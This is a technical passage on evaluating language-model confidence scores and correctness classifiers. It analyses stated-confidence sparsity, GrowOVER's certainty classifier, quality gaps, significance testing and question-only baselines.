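In the example, allowing 10% errors instead of 5% gained no coverage, because no threshold lay between scores of 0.95 and 0.80. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, Amazon) shows that such gaps are common when a language model states its confidence as a number. The researchers asked Qwen3 32B to label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its replies gave exactly 95.

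Rejecting 23.6% of the labels gave an accuracy of 97.9%. A developer who wanted 98% had to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%. Coverage therefore fell by 16 points to meet a target only 0.1 points higher.

Scores with few distinct values also distort measures that average over thresholds. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy among the remaining answers against the share rejected. By convention, accuracy is 100% when every answer is rejected. Some researchers join the points on this curve with straight lines, and others hold accuracy level until the next real threshold. If a score gives the same value to all 1,000 answers in the example, its curve has only one real point, 70% accuracy with nothing rejected, plus the conventional point at the other end. The area under the curve is 0.85 if a straight line joins the two points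 and 0.70 if accuracy is held level. The extra 0.15 is an artefact, because no threshold on a constant score can raise accuracy above 70%.

The same thing happened with real scores. Averaged over four classification tasks, the methods changed places when the researchers replaced straight lines with steps:

| Method (Qwen3 32B) | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
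| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence for the best of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among samples fell from first place to last. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities weren't available, it fell from first to fourth of four. Token probability has so many distinct values that the method of joining points makes no difference.

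Merdjanovska and colleagues also found a way to get more values with little computation. They averaged over the digits the model might have written, instead of taking a stated "95" literally. If the model gave the tens digit a probability of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8, and was sure that the second digit was 5, the confidence becomes 87 + 5 = 92. On the film reviews this produced 630 distinct values, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting only 28.1% of the labels. The area with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as averaging four samples, with a quarter of the computation. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the benefit came from finer control rather than better ranking.

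### The accuracy of GrowOVER's classifier

Ko and colleagues report the accuracy of their certainty classifier for each month of 2023 that they tested:

| | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 79.0% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 74.9% |
| Dialogue | 59.0% | 58.6% | 58.3% | 58.6% |

The paper gives no base rate, AUROC or table of outcomes. It describes the figures as covering "all data points" except the classifier's training examples, but its label rule covers only three of the six combinations of question kind and search result. It doesn't explain what counted as the right verdict for the other three.

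The paper may have counted "reliable" as the right verdict for every Unchanged question, whatever the search had found. About 88% of the September test questions were Unchanged, so always answering "reliable" would then have beaten the classifier by nine points. But other figures in the paper are evidence against this. The average answer scores in September were 53.7 for trusted answers, 28.2 for rejected ones and 43.5 for all, so the classifier must have trusted about 60% of the answers. Even if all of those were answers to Unchanged questions, and the 12% that were New or Changed were therefore all rejected, its accuracy would have been about 60% + 12% = 72%, which is below the reported accuracy.

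Ko and colleagues may instead have compared the verdicts with the correctness of the answers. If each answer were either fully right or fully wrong, the same averages would give an accuracy of 0.60 × 53.7% + 0.40 × 71.8% = 61%, well below 79%. Counting partly right answers differently could change that result, but they mention no cut-off for treating an answer as correct.

Most likely, they scored only the questions that the label rule covers. In that case, 79.0% measures how well the classifier reproduces the rule, which doesn't depend on the model's answer. The base rate then depends on how often the search found the evidence, and they don't report this for the first search. If the search succeeded on half of the questions of every kind, 88% of the labelled cases would be "reliable". If it succeeded on 30%, the share would be 75%. Always answering "reliable" might therefore have been more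 or less accurate than the classifier.

The verdicts for questions probably carry some information about the labels. A classifier that trusts 60% of cases at random can agree with any set of labels at most 60% of the time on average, and this one agreed 79% of the time. This comparison assumes that the classifier trusted a similar share of the cases that Ko and colleagues scored. For dialogue, the averages imply that it trusted about 48% of cases, so random verdicts could agree with the labels at most 52% of the time on average, and the classifier's 59% is only a little higher. Ko and colleagues suggest that the chat history in the prompt makes certainty harder to judge. We can't tell from either accuracy figure how many wrong answers the classifier trusted.

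The decline from 79.0% to 74.9% is also hard to interpret. With tens of thousands of questions, it would be too large to be due to chance. The classifier and the language model didn't change during those months, but the questions did. The share of Unchanged questions that rested on sentences newer than the model's training rose from zero in September to at least 12% in October and at least 25% in December. The assumption behind the "reliable" label no longer holds for these questions, so some of the decline may come from worse labels. That explanation fits October, when most of the drop occurred, but not November, when accuracy rose slightly.

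A test with a different search component, Contriever, shows that the classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of the system's usefulness. In September, the average answer score fell by about half, from 43.5 to 21.1, and the share of trusted answers implied by the averages fell from 60% to 36%. Accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 77.2%. In dialogue, the average answer score fell from 4.68 to 2.57, while accuracy rose from 59.0% to 66.6%.

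The missing measures may still be recoverable, because Ko and colleagues published the questions, the classifier's training sets and the code that runs the system. A researcher could retrain the classifier, mark each answer right or wrong, and record the probability of "reliable" that the classifier gives it. Those records would be enough to calculate the base rate, both error rates, AUROC and the risk-coverage curve.

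## What does the gap between trusted and rejected answers show?

Besides accuracy, Ko and colleagues report a quality gap as evidence for their classifier. The gap is the average score of the answers it trusted minus the average score of the answers it rejected, both measured before any second search. Scores run from 0 to 100, using F1 for questions and BLEU for dialogue.

| | Trusted | Rejected | All | Gap |
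|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, September | 53.7 | 28.2 | 43.5 | 25.5 |
| Questions, December | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 24.1 |
| Dialogue, September | 6.03 | 3.44 | 4.68 | 2.59 |
| Dialogue, December | 6.13 | 3.45 | 4.70 | 2.68 |

Ko and colleagues call the gap significant and conclude that the classifier can predict the language model's certainty and reliability. They report no significance test, so they may only mean that the gap is large. The gap is direct evidence only about reliability, because it measures a difference in answer quality. Whether the classifier also detects certainty depends on why the trusted answers are better.

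### How many answers did the classifier trust?

The earlier estimates of coverage, 60% for September's questions and 48% for dialogue, follow from the three averages. The overall average is c times the trusted average plus (1 − c) times the rejected average, where c is the coverage. Solving for c gives:

c = (all − rejected) / (trusted − rejected)  (11)

For September's questions this is 15.3 / 25.5, and rounding in the published averages could shift the result by less than half a point.

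For dialogue with Contriever, the alternative search component, the September averages were 4.44 for trusted answers, 2.53 for rejected ones and 2.57 for all. The same calculation gives coverage of 0.04 / 1.91, or about 2%. The classifier would have rejected roughly 98 of every 100 replies, even though the gap of 1.91 looks large and Ko and colleagues also describe it as significant.

These figures are probably a mistake. In all four months, the trusted averages equal the overall scores of a different system in the same paper, which puts all three passages into a single prompt and uses the original search component. The rejected averages equal that system's scores with Contriever. Someone may have copied the wrong rows, in which case the real coverage is unknown.

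A large gap can occur when the classifier trusts very few answers. Suppose a model gets 435 of 1,000 answers right and a classifier trusts only one answer, which happens to be correct. Accuracy is then 100% for the trusted answer and 43.4% for the rejected ones, a gap of almost 57 points, even though the classifier rejected 434 correct answers.

The evidence for AB-RAG illustrates the opposite case, in which the classifier rejects hardly anything. Kamthan compared the accuracy of high-confidence and low-confidence answers and concluded that the confidence estimate reliably separates right from wrong. In three comparisons, high-confidence answers scored 57.6%, 36.5% and 51.6%, while low-confidence answers scored 0%, 0% and 22.2% respectively. But in one case the low-confidence group contained only one question, so its accuracy could only be 0% or 100%.

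Coverage also determines how much the gap improves the average score a user sees. Someone who saw only GrowOVER's trusted answers in September would get an average score of 53.7 instead of 43.5, but no answer to 40% of the questions. That improvement of 10.2 points is smaller than the gap of 25.5 because the improvement equals the gap multiplied by the share of rejected answers, here 0.4 × 25.5. If a system rejects one answer in 200, even a gap of 57 points improves the average by less than 0.3 points.

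### What determines the size of the gap?

When every answer is either right or wrong, the gap has an exact formula. Let TPR be the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that are trusted), p the base rate (the share of all answers that are correct) and c the share of all answers that are trusted. Answers that are both correct and trusted make up TPR × p of the total, so the share correct among trusted answers is TPR × p / c. Among rejected answers, it is (1 − TPR) × p / (1 − c). The gap is the first share minus the second, which simplifies to p × (TPR − c) / [c(1 − c)].

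Coverage itself is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), which makes TPR − c equal to (TPR − FPR) × (1 − p). Therefore:

gap = (TPR − FPR) × p(1 − p) / [c(1 − c)]  (12)

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) give the same relation in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, but they call the gap "markedness" and TPR − FPR "informedness", terms that come from the computer scientist David Powers.

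The last part of the formula is always positive, so the gap is above zero exactly when the classifier trusts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A real gap therefore shows that the verdicts carry some information about correctness. It is harder to tell how much, because p and c also affect the gap's size.

Papers disagree on how seriously imbalance biases this gap, also called markedness. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, describes markedness as an unbiased measure of performance above chance, while Chicco and colleagues write that class and prediction imbalance strongly bias it. The two positions can be largely reconciled. Uninformative verdicts give an expected gap of zero at any base rate, which fits Powers's description, but two classifiers with the same TPR and FPR can have very different gaps if the language models they judge differ in accuracy.

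GrowOVER's September figures can go into the formula if F1 is treated as a share of correct answers, so that an average of 43.5 means 43.5% right. Then p is 0.435, c is 0.60 and the gap is 0.255, which gives:

TPR − FPR = 0.255 × (0.60 × 0.40) / (0.435 × 0.565) = 0.25

On this reading, the classifier would trust 74% of correct answers and 49% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.62, and its ordinary accuracy would be 61%, compared with 56.5% for rejecting every answer. A gap of 25 points can therefore sound impressive even when the classifier trusts about half of the wrong answers.

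The reading is idealised because F1 gives partial credit. In the extreme case, if every trusted answer scored exactly 53.7 and every rejected one exactly 28.2, counting scores above 50 as correct would mean the classifier had made no mistakes. Real scores are surely nowhere near that extreme, but we would need the individual scores to know how far the true balanced accuracy is from 0.62.

Even with partial credit, the verdicts account for at least 6% of the variation in F1, and perhaps much more. The correlation between verdict and score is the gap multiplied by the standard deviation of the verdicts and divided by that of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.435, the standard deviation is largest when every score is 0 or 1, where it is 0.496. The correlation must therefore be at least 0.255 × 0.490 / 0.496, or 0.25, which gives 6% when squared.

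The formula also helps to compare tests with different base rates. With Contriever, the September gap for questions was 11.4 points, less than half of the original 25.5. But the average answer also scored much lower, at 21.1, and coverage was 36%. Under the same idealisation, TPR − FPR fell from 0.25 to 0.16, proportionally less than the gap did. A better language model would also shrink the gap, to only 11 points if the model were right 90% of the time and the classifier kept its TPR and FPR. So a small gap for a current model would not mean that its classifier is worse than the one Ko and colleagues built for Llama 2.

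The gap does not measure calibration, because it depends only on which answers the classifier trusts. GrowOVER's gap would be the same whether every trusted answer had a "reliable" probability of 0.40 or 0.99.

The gap between trusted and rejected answers also does not show what caused it. Powers uses the example of clouds and rain, which predict each other to different degrees, and warns that the stronger direction of prediction need not be the direction of causation. For GrowOVER, a gap would appear if the classifier detected how certain the language model was, but also if the classifier detected only whether the passage contained the answer or how hard the question was.

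### Why are the dialogue scores so much closer together?

A point of F1 is not equivalent to a point of BLEU, so it means almost nothing that the gap for questions is ten times the gap for dialogue. A good conversational reply may score low on BLEU because it shares few runs of words with the reference. When a user asked how the Marshall Islands got their name, the model replied that they were named after Captain John Marshall. The reference reply names him too, but the two replies share no run of four words.

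Ratios make the two tasks easier to compare. In September, trusted answers scored 1.90 times as high as rejected ones for questions and 1.75 times as high for dialogue. For questions with Contriever, the ratio was 1.67. By this measure, the classifier does only slightly worse on dialogue than on questions, which is surprising because its accuracy was 59% on dialogue and 79% on questions.

Ratios also have a weakness, because they depend on whether one counts success or failure. For questions, rejected answers fell short of a perfect score by 71.8 points and trusted ones by 46.3, a ratio of 1.55. For dialogue, the shortfalls were 96.56 and 93.97, a ratio of 1.03. When nearly every answer scores low, the gap will look large as a ratio of scores and negligible as a ratio of shortfalls.

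Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of its scores would be better, because it would show how far apart the two groups are compared with the ordinary variation between answers. Ko and colleagues don't report standard deviations, but anyone who reran the system could calculate them.

### The gap within each kind of question

Unchanged questions have higher scores than New or Changed ones, and the classifier learned to associate "reliable" with Unchanged questions, so it may merely be recognising the kind of question. We can check this using Ko and colleagues' breakdown by kind, averaged over the four months. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their averages, and the final one again treats F1 as a share of correct answers.

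| Kind | Trusted | Rejected | Gap | Ratio | Coverage | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50.3 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 1.93 | 50% | 0.26 |
| Changed | 39.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 1.97 | 52% | 0.23 |
| Unchanged | 52.4 | 27.3 | 25.1 | 1.92 | 65% | 0.23 |

The classifier trusts Unchanged questions more often, but it does more than recognise the kind of question. If that were all it did, there would be no gap between trusted and rejected answers within any one kind. The gaps within New and Unchanged are about as large as the overall gap.

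At the coverages in the table, the different mix of question kinds among trusted and rejected answers contributes less than half a point to the gap. Over the four months, the average scores before any second search were 43.6 for Unchanged questions, 38.1 for New ones and about 30 for Changed ones. Even a classifier that trusted the answers to every Unchanged question and rejected all the others would produce a gap of only about 6 points.

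(The breakdown does not quite fit the monthly figures. Averaged over the four months, those give 52.9 for trusted answers and 28.5 for rejected ones, and both are higher than the averages for every single kind, which is impossible if they describe the same answers. The discrepancies are too small to affect the argument, but the coverages are best read as approximate.)

Changed questions have a smaller gap mainly because the model answers fewer of them correctly. The classifier does not seem to have trouble with outdated facts, since the ratio is as high for Changed questions as for the other kinds and TPR − FPR is the same as for Unchanged questions.

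Pooled figures can mislead in the same way when a test mixes different kinds of error. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides wrong answers into two types and shows that a detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average of its AUROCs for the two. The overall figure can therefore differ between models just because a larger share of one model's errors are of the easily detected type. A breakdown like Ko and colleagues' fixes this, but only for the categories that someone thought to separate. Each kind of question still includes easy and hard ones, and searches that found the evidence and searches that missed it.

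### Could the gap be due to chance?

A permutation test shows how likely a gap is to arise by luck. Averages alone can't show this, as Powers points out about all such measures. Suppose a classifier trusts three answers, all correct, and rejects three, all wrong. If its verdicts were unrelated to correctness, any three of the six answers would be equally likely to be trusted. Only one of the 20 possible sets of three gives a gap of 100 points, so the probability of a result this good by luck is 5%.

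With thousands of answers, a computer samples the possibilities instead of listing them. It keeps the scores fixed, shuffles the verdicts among the answers and recalculates the gap, perhaps 2,000 times. If b of B shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is:

p-value = (b + 1) / (B + 1)  (13)

*The Detectability Gap* uses this convention for a related test. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible value is about 0.0005.

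GrowOVER had about 36,400 questions in September, excluding the classifier's training examples. With 60% coverage, shuffling the verdicts would typically give a gap within about half a point of zero. The real gap is nearly 50 times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The similar gaps in later months add less support than they seem to, because about 87% of October's questions were carried over from September. The later tests mostly show that the classifier still works on the same questions with updated documents.

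### What shuffling cannot rule out

A stricter version of the test shuffles the correctness labels before training. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) ran this test on probes that predict whether four language models answer medical questions correctly. The probes had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 when trained on the real labels, but the average over all layers was 0.488 when they were trained on shuffled labels, about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

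The shuffled-label test cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure in the hidden states. Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the hidden states, including links through the question's length or subject, so a probe that relied entirely on such features would also fail when trained on shuffled labels. The test is better at exposing faults in the procedure. For example, when the researchers picked the best layer for each probe, shuffled labels gave AUROCs as high as 0.62, so choosing a layer by its test result can make a worthless probe look useful.

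*PARALLAX* (2026) therefore adds a comparison with a classifier that reads only the text. For detectors of false answers with an AUROC above 0.85, it calculates a margin of error, shuffles the test labels 30 times and measures the detector's lead over the text-only classifier. One detector did better than chance on two collections of answers, but the text-only classifier did better still. A permutation test alone would have passed it. (The paper reports the average AUROC over the shuffles, which is not very informative, because it tends towards 0.5 for any score whatsoever. The spread of the shuffled values shows what chance can do.)

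### Questions from the same article

The permutation test also treats every question as independent evidence. GrowOVER has about three questions per article, and they may share passages, so the model's successes and the classifier's mistakes are likely to cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that grouping makes no difference if scores within a group are unrelated, but that each group counts as only one observation if they are perfectly correlated.

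A bootstrap by article takes this into account. The researcher draws articles at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, so some articles appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then calculates the gap using all the questions from each drawn article, with their scores and verdicts. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval. Ko and colleagues published their questions grouped by article, which makes articles easy to draw, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a function that resamples whole groups.

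How much wider the interval becomes depends on the data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, in 200 groups of six pairs that shared background literature. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models. For GrowOVER, even perfect correlation within articles would only raise the standard error of the September gap from about 0.5 points to about 0.9, which would leave the gap far from zero.

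September had only 45 Changed questions after the classifier's training examples were excluded. With about half of them trusted, the margin of error for the gap could be as large as 25 points either way, so the September data alone can't establish a gap of 19 points. For dialogue, only 23 Changed turns remained.

The four months together had 974 Changed questions, enough to reduce the margin to about 6 points if every question counts equally. The gap of 19.3 points is clearly real, but its difference from the 25.1 points for Unchanged questions is near the limit of what chance could produce. Testing every kind of question in every month for both tasks would take 24 tests. If none of the gaps were real, we should still expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% level. *evalci* can correct its comparisons between models for this problem.

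### Comparison with a simpler signal

Chance can't explain the overall gap, so a more useful test is whether a simpler signal would produce one as large. The comparison is fair only at equal coverage, because trusted answers usually get better as a system trusts fewer of them. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average accuracy across twelve models of 88.8% on the most confident 80% of predictions and 94.3% on the most confident half. The gap also changes with coverage. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the same score gives a gap of 31 points at 20% coverage, 38 at 60% and 44 at 80%.

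Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, made a comparison of this kind with six open models and 920 yes-or-no health questions. Their simple signal was the model's probability for its answer. Their learned score was half of that probability minus half of a small classifier's estimate of the chance that the answer was confidently wrong. They chose thresholds on training questions to trust about 75%, 50% or 25% of the answers, then applied them to new questions.

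The table shows how much more accurate the trusted answers were with the learned score than with the simple signal, in percentage points:

| Documents in the prompt | 75% coverage | 50% coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misleading document | 7.2 | 20.4 | 33.4 |
| A misleading document, then a correct one | 3.6 | 10.4 | 14.4 |

In the first row, where the only document was misleading, the simple signal was a weak baseline because trusting the answers with the highest probability gave slightly lower accuracy than trusting all of them. The learned score also benefited from training on prompts with the same arrangement of documents as the test. In the first row's condition, the small classifier had an AUROC of 0.718 when trained this way and 0.460 when trained on other arrangements. The comparison therefore supports the learned score mainly for developers who know what kind of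 documents to expect.

For GrowOVER, the natural baseline is perplexity, which Llama 2 provides with every answer for almost no extra computation. A researcher could rank September's answers by perplexity, trust the best 60% and compare the resulting gap with 25.5 points. If answers were simply right or wrong, a perfect ranking would give a gap of 72.5 points at this coverage, so another signal could do much better. The bootstrap by article should record the difference between the two gaps on each resample, because both signals judge the same answers and luck in the choice of articles affects both.

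## Is the classifier reading the model's certainty or the difficulty of the question?

A classifier can produce a quality gap without any information about the language model's state. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 easy questions right and 20% of 500 hard ones. A classifier that trusts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one has a quality gap of 60 points and an AUROC of 0.80. It only has to tell easy questions from hard ones, perhaps by their subject or wording. Among the easy questions alone, its AUROC is 0.5 because it trusts every answer.

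A classifier that reads only the question's difficulty would ignore the documents. It would trust the model's answer of "John Ford" after the original Stagecoach page and "Howard Hawks" after the altered one, since the question is the same. Researchers measure how much of a classifier's success comes from difficulty by comparing it with a question-only baseline, which is given the question but nothing from the model being judged.

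### What the question alone predicts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built such a baseline from sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters. They had Llama 3 8B answer questions without documents, marked the answers, and trained a small network to predict the marks from sBERT's embedding of the question. The network can learn from the marks which subjects Llama is weak in, but it has no information about Llama's internal state when Llama answers a question. The network's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets.

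Part of this success comes from the form of the question. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical answer. Faulty reference answers also contribute. ParaRel, a set of questions about facts such as a person's field of work, lists only physics for Daniel Bernoulli, who also worked in mathematics and medicine. An answer of "mathematics" therefore counts as wrong, and the baseline can learn that field-of-work questions are often marked wrong.

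Seo and colleagues then made these patterns harder to use. They removed questions with two possible answers from HotpotQA, and they divided ParaRel so that the subjects in the test did not appear in training. They did both with Mintaka, where they removed numerical questions too. The probe in this table is a small network trained on Llama's hidden state:

| Question set | Question-only AUROC | Probe AUROC |
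|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all questions | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| ParaRel, same subjects in training and test | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, different subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types, different subjects | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The probe lost accuracy whenever the baseline did, so it must have relied partly on the same patterns. HotpotQA gives clearer evidence of this than ParaRel, because the new ParaRel split removes a shortcut but also tests the probe on unfamiliar material, which could lower its score even if it had never used the shortcut.

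The new division didn't lower the AUROC of a signal that can carry less information about the subject. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this signal had an AUROC of 0.69 with the original division and 0.73 with the new one, slightly higher than the probe's 0.70. A single number can still reflect difficulty, since a model tends to be less certain on hard questions.

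### Can the question's share be subtracted?

Seo and colleagues estimate what the model's own state contributes by subtraction:

model's contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the question-only baseline  (14)

On ParaRel the result is 0.06 with the original division and 0.13 with different subjects. On HotpotQA it rises from 0.12 to 0.18 when the two-choice questions are removed. Seo and colleagues conclude that a probe makes more use of information about the model when the question gives less away. (For the full HotpotQA set they subtract 0.684, a figure that their first table gives for another dataset. With the 0.701 listed for HotpotQA, the first remainder is 0.10.)

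The subtraction assumes the two kinds of information contribute additively to AUROC, but AUROC has a ceiling of 1 and isn't additive. Suppose a signal about the model has an AUROC of 0.70 and is independent of the question-only score, and both have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. If the question-only score has an AUROC of 0.83, the best combination of the two would reach 0.86, a gain of 0.03. If the question-only score has an AUROC of 0.58, the best combination would reach 0.71, a gain of 0.13. The same signal therefore seems to contribute four times as much in the second case.

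Under these assumptions, the signal about the model would need an AUROC of 0.78 with the original division and 0.69 with different subjects to produce the ParaRel results. It would have become weaker even though the remainder after subtraction doubled. The real signals surely don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows that a larger remainder need not mean a larger contribution from the model.

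Accuracy and AUROC also support opposite conclusions about the same probe. When Seo and colleagues used accuracy instead of AUROC on HotpotQA, removing the two-choice questions reduced the remainder from 6.9 percentage points to 0.3.

Another problem is that the subtraction credits the question with all the information it shares with the model's state, which makes the model's contribution look too small. For example, the wording of a question may reveal that it is about an obscure person, and the model's state may reflect uncertainty because the person is obscure. Seo and colleagues describe their method as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides credit among contributors. But a Shapley value averages over the orders in which contributors can be added, while the subtraction uses only the order with the question first.

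The error can also go in the other direction if sBERT misses something about the question. A small encoder may encode that a question is about a politician but not how rarely that politician appears in print. A larger encoder might encode both, which would shrink the remainder without any change in the probe.

### Using another language model as the control

A second language model of similar size makes a stronger baseline than sBERT because it can represent much more about a question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested this baseline with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used a model's own hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether its answer would be correct, and others used another model's hidden state to make the same prediction.

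On three sets of factual questions, Gemma's own probe did better than the outside probes, while the other two models' own probes did about the same as the outside ones. On two sets of mathematics problems, no model's own probe had an advantage.

This result doesn't prove that the probes detect only difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues found that any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so if Gemma's hidden state indicates whether Gemma will answer correctly, it will usually indicate whether Llama will too. An outside probe can therefore do well even if each model has information about its own success that the question does not reveal.

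They therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden state now predicted its success better than the other model's did, on all three factual sets and for all three models. The advantage was small. Averaged over layers, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for these three models in a later version of the test, which added a fourth, larger model as a possible outside source. At the best layers it was 0.03 to 0.08. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the model has to retrieve a fact before its state can show whether the retrieval worked. There was still no advantage for mathematics.

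Selecting questions on which the two models disagree may exaggerate the difference. A probe that learned to use Gemma's own success signal as a stand-in for Llama's will do badly on these questions, and some of the gap may come from that. But this could only happen if Gemma's hidden state held information specific to Gemma, so the experiment is still evidence that hidden states contain information about the individual model, at least for factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues also found a small effect of this kind when they compared two models in 2022.

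A developer may not need to train a separate correctness predictor for each model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a model has no noticeable advantage in predicting whether its own answers are correct. A single predictor based on Qwen3 8B and trained on several models' past results did better than predictors trained separately for each model.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that seems more favourable to probes. It compared a probe with a classifier that used OpenAI's embedding of the question. On TriviaQA, where both were trained, the question-only classifier was slightly better. On new questions about which country a city is in, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.05 to 0.18, depending on the language model, and on questions about notable people's birth years, by 0.10 to 0.22. The probe must therefore have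 used information that the embedding lacked or that the other classifier failed to learn. That information could still be something any language model would represent, such as how well known a city is, and the experiment did not use a second language model to test for that.

### Designing difficulty out of the test

A researcher can also choose a task in which difficulty cannot predict the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Each list appeared twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with that conclusion made invalid by a single edit. The difficulty of the premises therefore doesn't help distinguish the valid conclusion from the invalid one.

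Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, was asked whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times and was right exactly half the time. A probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data. A score based on word overlap between the premises and the conclusion reached 0.76, and a text encoder reached 0.64. Most of the information was also in the model's output, where the amount by which "yes" was more probable than "no" had an AUROC of 0.89.

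Even here, some of the probe's success came from the text. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that the model could not check whether the conclusion followed, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82, because an edited sentence is often less plausible in itself. When the edit kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUROC was close to chance without the premises (0.59) and 0.92 with them, so the model must have computed something about the argument.

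The same researchers got a different result when models had to write the conclusion themselves. Before the model wrote anything, four simple features of the problem, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success on new material better than any probe. After the model had written its conclusion, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, also did better than the probes. For Qwen3 4B, these text features had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise without looking at the model's internal states. A GrowOVER-style classifier makes its prediction before the answer exists, so it resembles the first of these cases more than the yes-or-no test.

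### The type of task as a shortcut

Difficulty can also vary with the task, so a classifier can raise its score on a test that mixes tasks by identifying the task. RAGTruth is a collection of language models' responses to prompts with source material, in which people marked content that the source did not support. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record of details such as its address and opening hours.

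In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that the business descriptions contained far more errors than the other two, so they built a naive classifier that flags every business description and nothing else. On Llama 2 7B's responses, it had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that measures how the model's layers use the source and the model's stored knowledge, had 0.73 in one version and 0.75 in another. Two detectors based on hidden states had 0.70 and 0.71.

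Dubanowska and colleagues' results imply that the test contained 150 responses per task, with errors in 123 business descriptions, 52 answers and 51 summaries. The naive classifier flags all 150 business descriptions, which include 123 of the 226 faulty responses (54%) and 27 of the 224 sound ones (12%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict equals its balanced accuracy, which here is (0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71.

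When Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP on one task at a time, its AUROC was 0.64 for answers, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions. The overall AUROC of 0.73 can be higher than all three because it compares every faulty response with every sound one, and only 27% of these pairs come from the same task. Based on the published figures, ReDeEP ranked about 55% of the same-task pairs correctly and 80% of the others.

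Hidden states make this shortcut easy to take. A linear probe on the last layer of Llama 2 7B identified the business task, whose prompts contain data in a distinctive format, with an AUROC of 1.0. Another linear probe, trained to detect errors, had an AUROC of 0.80 overall and between 0.64 and 0.69 on the separate tasks. Its overall score is inflated, but the separate scores show that it carried some information about errors within each task. (The same paper also tests detectors on new tasks and datasets, where most did little better than chance.)

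### Separating questions and separating answers

Each task contains easy and hard questions, so scoring the classifier separately on each task does not completely remove the effect of difficulty. Comparing several answers to the same question does, because the question's difficulty is the same for every answer.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions that a model answers ten times each. The model gets the first right nine times and the second right once. A score gives 1 to every answer to the first question and 0 to every answer to the second.

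The two questions together have ten right answers and ten wrong ones, which form 100 right-wrong pairs. In 81 pairs, the right answer is to the first question and the wrong answer is to the second, so the right answer has the higher score. In one pair, the questions are reversed, so the wrong answer has the higher score. In the other 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.9. Within each question, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

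In general, the pooled figure is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = (same-question pairs × A + different-question pairs × B) / all pairs  (15)

Here A is the share of same-question pairs that the score ranks correctly, and B is the share of different-question pairs that it ranks correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' data, different-question pairs made up 99% of all pairs on average, so the pooled AUROC would hardly change if A dropped to 0.5.

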